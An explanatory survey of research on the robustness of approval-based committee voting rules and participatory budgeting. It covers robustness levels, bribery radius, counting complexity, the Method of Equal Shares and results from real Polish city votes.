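The smallest attack that would change a result also shows how close the result was. In 2017, Faliszewski and colleagues proposed rating losing candidates by the cheapest bribery that would have put them on the committee. In the nine-voter election, p needed four more approvals under AV, while c needed only one to tie with b for the second seat. Voters tick the wrong box and machines misread ballots, so election officials may want to recount or audit the votes if a handful of changes would have produced a different committee.

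### How much one approval can change

Bredereck and colleagues introduced two measures of robustness for ranked ballots, the robustness level of a rule and the robustness radius of an election. Later work, including *Robustness of Greedy Approval Rules* (Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek, 2022), applies them to approval ballots.

A rule's robustness level is the largest number of committee members that changing a single approval can force out. Because committees can tie, the exact definition compares sets of winning committees. The level is the smallest number ℓ such that, for every election and every change to a single approval, each committee that won before the change shares at least k − ℓ members with some committee that wins after it.

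AV has robustness level 1, because an added approval raises the score of only one candidate, who can replace only the weakest member. CCAV and PAV have level k, the committee size, so one added approval can replace the whole committee. Suppose there are three seats and six candidates, a₁, a₂, a₃, b₁, b₂ and b₃. Nine voters each approve one a and one b, one voter for each pair, and a tenth voter approves nobody. Under either rule, the committees {a₁, a₂, a₃} and {b₁, b₂, b₃} tie with a score of nine. Any mixed committee scores less, because some voter approves two of its members. If the tenth voter approves a₁, the committee of a's scores ten and becomes the only winner, so the b's lose all three seats.

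The same ballots work for GreedyCC, sequential PAV and Phragmén's rule if ties favour the b's. Before the change, the b's win one after another. After it, a₁ wins the first seat and uses up one supporter of each b, so a₂ and a₃ take the other two.

SAV has level k for additions, as the earlier example with two voters showed. It also has level k for deletions. Suppose there are two seats and three ballots. The first approves a₁, a₂ and s, the second approves b and five others, and the third approves b and a different five. Candidates a₁, a₂, s and b each have a third of a point, so b and s can win together. If the first voter drops s, a₁ and a₂ rise to half a point each and take both seats. The level for moves is 1 because a move changes only two candidates' scores.

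The table gives the results that Faliszewski and colleagues collected in their 2026 paper on robustness. The table's last two columns cover the radius and the counting problem, both explained below.

| Rule | Level, adding or deleting | Level, moving | Computing the radius | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV | 1 | 1 | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| SAV | k | 1 | Polynomial | #P-complete |
| CCAV, PAV | k | k | NP-hard | – |
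| GreedyCC, sequential PAV, Phragmén | k | k | NP-complete | – |

Bredereck and colleagues proved that a winning committee is easy to find if the rule has a low robustness level, elects the committee with the highest score, and has scores that are easy to compute. Their proof is for ranked ballots, but the argument also works for approvals. The algorithm starts from an election with an obvious winner, such as one where every voter approves the same k candidates, and turns it into the real election one approval at a time. If the level is 1, some winning committee after each step differs from the previous one in at most one member, so with 100 candidates and ten seats the algorithm scores only 901 committees per step. Finding a winning committee is NP-hard under CCAV and PAV, so neither rule can have a constant level unless P = NP. A rule can also have a high level even though its winners are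 easy to compute, as SAV does, with level k for additions and deletions.

### How many changes alter the result

The robustness radius of an election is the smallest number of changes that alters the set of winning committees, even if only by creating or breaking a tie. In the nine-voter election, the radius for additions is 1 under all four of the main rules. Adding c to ballot 3 makes {a, c} tie with {a, b} under AV, SAV and PAV, and adding p to ballot 2 creates a third winning committee under CCAV. The radius is this small even though p is far from a seat under most of these rules.

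For AV, the radius depends on the gap in approvals between the last winner and the best loser. If the gap is ten, it takes ten additions, ten deletions or five moves to create a tie. If the two are already tied, one change is almost always enough to alter the result, which makes Janeczko and Faliszewski's finding that ties are common more worrying.

Under SAV, the algorithm looks, for each winner x and loser y, for the fewest changes that bring y's score level with x's. Only one pair has to change places, so the covering problems that make SAV bribery hard do not arise.

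Under CCAV and PAV, it is NP-hard to decide whether a single change to the votes can alter the result. Faliszewski and colleagues prove this by reduction from exact cover by triples, which asks whether κ of the given triples can cover all 3κ elements without overlapping. In the election they construct, a default committee wins, and extra voters ensure that any committee mixing its members with other candidates scores too little. The only other committees that come close consist of κ triples. Such a committee trails by exactly one point if its triples cover every element, and by more if they overlap. One added approval therefore creates a tie only if an exact cover exists.

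Under the greedy rules, the problem is hard because of the order in which candidates win. Faliszewski and colleagues again start from 3κ elements and 3κ triples. The candidates are the triples, p and d, and there is a seat for all but one of them. The ballots ensure that every triple wins a seat and that p and d compete for the remaining one after κ triples have won. All of p's main supporters also approve d, as does a group of voters for each element, who also approve the triples containing that element. Under GreedyCC, such a group stops counting as soon as one of its triples wins. So d loses its whole lead only if the first κ triples cover every element, and p then wins on a tie-break. The attacker can add κ approvals to empty ballots, enough to choose which triples win first. In the three-by-three grid, adding one approval for each row puts p on the committee instead of d.

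For CCAV and PAV, the radius is easier to compute when there are few candidates or few voters. The problem is FPT in either number, by the same methods as for bribery. For CCAV, it is W[2]-hard in the committee size, a result Faliszewski and colleagues credit to Misra and Sonar. With ranked ballots, Bredereck and colleagues found that the radius can be computed in polynomial time for k-Borda and Bloc voting. For Borda-CC, they proved that even deciding whether one swap of neighbouring candidates is enough to change the result is W[1]-hard in the committee size.

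### How likely a random error is to matter

With a radius of 1, a single change can alter the result, but a random error may not be one that does. We can use the counting version of the problem to calculate how likely random errors are to change the result. Let Y be the number of ways to add B approvals to an election, and X the number of those ways that leave the set of winning committees unchanged. If every way is equally likely, the result changes with probability 1 − X/Y.

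The nine voters could add 19 more approvals: two for a, four for b, five for c and eight for p. Under AV, adding one at random changes the result only if it goes to c, which has probability 5/19, or about 26%. There are 171 ways to add two. The result stays the same in the 91 ways that give c nothing and in the 20 that give one approval each to b and c, so two random additions change it with probability 60/171, or about 35%.

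For large elections, Faliszewski and colleagues count these ways by dynamic programming. When there is a single winning committee, the algorithm fixes the lowest final score among its members and requires every other candidate to stay below it. It then goes through the candidates one by one, counting the ways to distribute each possible number of added approvals among the candidates considered so far. If s of the n voters already approve a candidate, there are C(n − s, d) ways to give that candidate d more, where C is the binomial coefficient. Summing the counts over all possible lowest scores gives X in polynomial time.

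Under SAV, counting is #P-complete although computing the radius is easy. The proof uses a bipartite graph with N vertices on each side. Each vertex becomes a candidate, each edge becomes a ballot, and all 2N vertex candidates tie for one seat. Adding N approvals preserves this tie only if they go to filler candidates on the ballots of N edges that form a perfect matching, meaning that together they touch every vertex exactly once. Counting the perfect matchings in such a graph is #P-complete, although fast algorithms can find one.

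### Simulated elections

Faliszewski and colleagues (2022) tested AV, GreedyCC, sequential PAV and Phragmén's rule on artificial elections with 100 candidates, 100 voters and ten seats. All voters start with the same random approval set, which contains a fraction p of the candidates. Each approval or non-approval is then redrawn with probability φ, and a redrawn entry becomes an approval with probability p. Ballots are therefore identical at φ = 0 and completely random at φ = 1. The researchers generated 200 elections for each combination of p (0.1 and 0.3) and φ (four values from 0.25 to 1). They then added between 1% and 95% of the missing approvals, or deleted the same share of the existing ones, and compared the committees before and after.

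AV, sequential PAV and Phragmén's rule behaved so similarly that their curves are often hard to tell apart, while GreedyCC stood out. Changing one approval can replace the whole committee under sequential PAV but at most one member under AV, yet random changes affected the two rules about equally in these elections. Robustness levels can therefore be a poor guide to how rules respond to random changes.

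Results were easier to change when ballots were more varied, as one would expect. They were also easier to change at p = 0.3 than at p = 0.1, which Faliszewski and colleagues call somewhat counterintuitive. The experiment's design probably explains much of this difference. At p = 0.1, the shared starting ballot has ten names, one for each seat. With φ = 0.25, each voter approves each of those ten with probability 77.5% and any other candidate with probability 2.5%, so the winners are far ahead. At p = 0.3, 30 candidates with nearly equal support compete for the ten seats.

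### The Method of Equal Shares

Researchers mostly get real votes from participatory budgeting. Pabulib, a public library of these votes, holds about 1,200 files, according to *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025). Most cities use the rule GreedyAV, which often underrepresents minorities. The best-known alternative is the Method of Equal Shares.

As described earlier, the voters start with equal shares of the budget and pay for projects they approve. A project's supporters split its cost equally, except that a voter who cannot afford a full share pays whatever they have left. Formally, if voter i has bᵢ left, a project is affordable if some fraction q satisfies

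Σ min(bᵢ, q × cost) = cost,

where the sum runs over the project's supporters. In each round, the method funds the affordable project with the smallest q and charges its supporters. It stops when no project is affordable. A variant minimises each supporter's actual payment, q × cost, instead of the fraction q.

Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting*, illustrate the method with ten voters and a budget of ten units:

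| Project | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7 | x₁, x₂, x₃, y₁, y₂, y₃ |
| b | 4 | z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄ |
| c | 3 | y₁, y₂, y₃ |
| d | 2 | x₂, x₃ |
| e | 2 | x₁ |

GreedyAV funds a, skips b because only three units remain, and then funds c, so the four z voters get nothing. Under Equal Shares each voter has one unit, so the six supporters of a cannot pay for it. The z voters buy b with q = 1/4, the y voters buy c with q = 1/3, and x₂ and x₃ buy d with q = 1/2. Only x₁ has no funded project.

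In real elections, the Method of Equal Shares spends only 45% of the budget on average, according to *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024). Cities therefore add a completion step. One common version raises every voter's initial share by one unit at a time and reruns the method until the outcome would exceed the budget. Another continues with Phragmén's rule, starting from the voters' remaining balances.

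### How close a losing project came

Under GreedyAV, it doesn't matter who gives a project its extra approvals. In the example, b would have won with two or three more approvals, depending on how ties are broken, or if it had cost one unit less. Under Equal Shares, who gives the extra approvals can decide whether the project wins. If x₂ and x₃ also approved e, they would buy it with x₁ instead of buying d. If z₁ and z₂ approved it instead, they would spend their money on b first, and e would still lose.

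Boehmer and colleagues therefore use several measures, listed here with the difficulty of computing them under the two proportional rules:

| Change that would make the project win | Phragmén | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Lower its cost | Fast | Fast |
| Add approvals from the most useful voters (optimistic) | Fast | Fast |
| Add enough approvals to win whoever gives them (pessimistic) | coNP-complete, FPT | FPT |
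| Add approvals from random voters, for a 50% chance | Sampling | Sampling |
| Add new voters who approve only this project | Fast | Repeated recounts |
| Have random supporters drop all other projects, for a 50% chance | Sampling | Sampling |

The optimistic measure is the fewest approvals a briber must add for p, changing nothing else, to make p win. For project e in the example, with ties going to the earlier letter, it is two approvals, from x₂ and x₃. The pessimistic measure is four, because three are not always enough. If all three come from z voters, e only ties with b, which wins the tie and uses up those voters' money. With any four new supporters, e would have the smallest q and win in the first round.

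An integer program computes the pessimistic measure by finding the largest group of new supporters that still fails to get the project funded. In every round, the group's money must not exceed the existing supporters' shortfall. Voters with the same balance in every round are interchangeable, so if the rule funds k projects, there are at most 2^k kinds of voter and the problem is FPT in k. In practice there are far fewer kinds, so the algorithm runs quickly, unlike many FPT algorithms.

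The study covered 551 approval votes from Pabulib and used Equal Shares completed by Phragmén's rule, which left 3,639 losing projects. The optimistic measure and the new-voter measure had a correlation of 0.98. The cost measure had lower correlations with the others, from 0.63 to 0.79, so a project can be close to winning in votes but not in price. For about a tenth of the projects, the pessimistic number of approvals was almost twice the optimistic one, so a campaigner who knows which voters to ask can save up to about half the effort.

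When approvals came from random voters, a project's chance of winning usually jumped from almost 0% to almost 100% within a narrow range. Persuading supporters to approve nothing else was enough to make 1,605 of the losing projects win. This almost never helped a project that needed at least twice as many approvals to win, and occasionally persuading more supporters hurt the project, because their unspent money went to a rival.

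The measures were quick to compute. On ten processor threads, all the measures that need no sampling, including the pessimistic one, took less than 20 seconds on 95% of the votes. The sampled measures took less than ten minutes on 88%.

### Three losers in Wieliczka

The Polish town of Wieliczka was the first place to use Equal Shares in a real vote, in 2023. It had a million zloty to spend, 64 projects and 6,586 voters. Boehmer and colleagues examined three of the losers:

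| Project | Cost (zloty) | Votes | Extra votes needed | Price cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 100,000 | 496 | About 3% | 20% |
| 18 | 51,000 | 163 | About 25% | About 20% |
| 67 | 16,500 | 140 | About 15% | 70% |

The extra votes in the table come from new voters who approve only that project. Project 21 needed about 15 more such votes to win. Project 18 would have lost even if its supporters had approved nothing else. An equal share of the budget was about 152 zloty, so its 163 supporters started with less than 25,000 zloty in total, before the completion step raised the shares. The 140 supporters of Project 67 started with more than 21,000 zloty and could have paid for it, but they spent most of their money on more popular projects first. Asking them to approve fewer projects would have helped its proposers more than cutting the price.

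### Random noise on real votes

The same library also shows how often small errors would change real results. In flip bribery, as *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) calls the problem, each change adds or deletes one approval. Under GreedyAV, deciding whether r flips can get a given project p funded is NP-complete even with one voter. Giving p more approvals may not help if an expensive rival uses up the money first. It can be better to move a cheap project ahead of that rival, which makes the rival unaffordable and lets p be funded later.

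An algorithm can count the successful sets of flips under GreedyAV in about 3^m steps for m projects. This is practical for the 224 of the 730 elections then in Pabulib that had at most ten projects, but others had up to 150. Boehmer and colleagues therefore estimated the probabilities by sampling. They used 460 approval elections and raised the noise level φ from 0 to 25% in steps of one percentage point, generating 100 noisy copies of each election at each level. To make a copy, they redrew each ballot entry with probability φ, keeping each voter's expected number of approvals the same. An election's 50% threshold is the lowest noise level at which more than half of the copies give a different outcome.

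| Rule | Threshold at most 25% | At most 10% | At most 5% | Median of those at most 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyAV | 77 | 34 | 17 | 12% |
| GreedyCost | 128 | 67 | 41 | 10% |
| Phragmén | 151 | 86 | 47 | 9% |
| Equal Shares | 187 | 121 | 75 | 7% |

Most results were stable under every rule, but Equal Shares was more than twice as likely as GreedyAV to have a threshold of 25% or less. Under a greedy rule, the outcome changes only if two projects swap places in the order. Under Equal Shares, an extra approval also changes who pays how much, and so what those voters can afford later. When outcomes did change, they rarely changed completely, and on average more than 95% of the funded projects kept their funding under every rule and at every noise level.

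Boehmer and colleagues sort the fragile projects by how their probability of winning changes as the noise increases. Some funded projects quickly become unlikely to win, which suggests that they won by luck. Others settle at about 50%, as if tied with a rival. In one vote, two funded projects with 458 and 555 approvals were each one approval ahead of a project that lost. For still others, the probability first falls and then rises again. Boehmer and colleagues recommend such an analysis after every vote, so that a city can consider funding projects that were effectively tied.

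### From random noise to deliberate attacks

Reversing a result takes far fewer changes when an attacker chooses them than when they are random. In a 2019 vote in the Warsaw area of Wrzeciono and Młociny, GreedyAV rejected a project with 268 approvals that cost about 185,000 zloty, and funded a much cheaper one with 269. Two changed approvals would have put the more expensive project ahead and got it funded. When approvals were instead flipped at random in copies of the vote, with an average of 102 flips per copy, that project was funded in 52.5% of the copies.

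If some set of r random flips changes a result, an attacker allowed r flips could make the same ones. But a result that is stable under random flips may still be vulnerable to an attack with few changes. If two projects are 100 approvals apart, an attacker can close the gap by adding 100 approvals. Random flips would typically have to number in the thousands to do so, because they help and harm each project about equally often.

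The performance measures are more informative about attacks, because the optimistic one assumes that the campaigner picks the best voters. The new-voter measure corresponds to control by adding voters, a realistic threat here because typically only 4% to 10% of a city's residents vote. In Wieliczka, about 15 more voters could have redirected 100,000 zloty. However, both measures assume that the attacker knows every ballot, and neither includes the cost of persuading a voter. They also cover only attempts to help a project win, not attempts to keep one out.

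The computing times show that worst-case hardness gives little protection against someone planning such a campaign. This conclusion applies best to votes of moderate size, because both studies left out votes on which the proportional rules took too long to run.

It is also unclear how far these findings apply to committees. Approval data from real committee elections are scarce, so *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections* (2025) also relies on Pabulib and sets the number of seats to half the number of projects. Many of the Pabulib votes come from Polish cities. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024), for example, gives the budgets of its 345 Pabulib votes in zloty. Project costs also affect results in ways that have no counterpart in committee elections. In the Warsaw vote, for instance, the larger project lost because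 too little money was left. The only other large real data sets that the 2025 paper identifies come from two blockchains. With up to 10,000 candidates and 40,000 voters, they were too large for its experiments.
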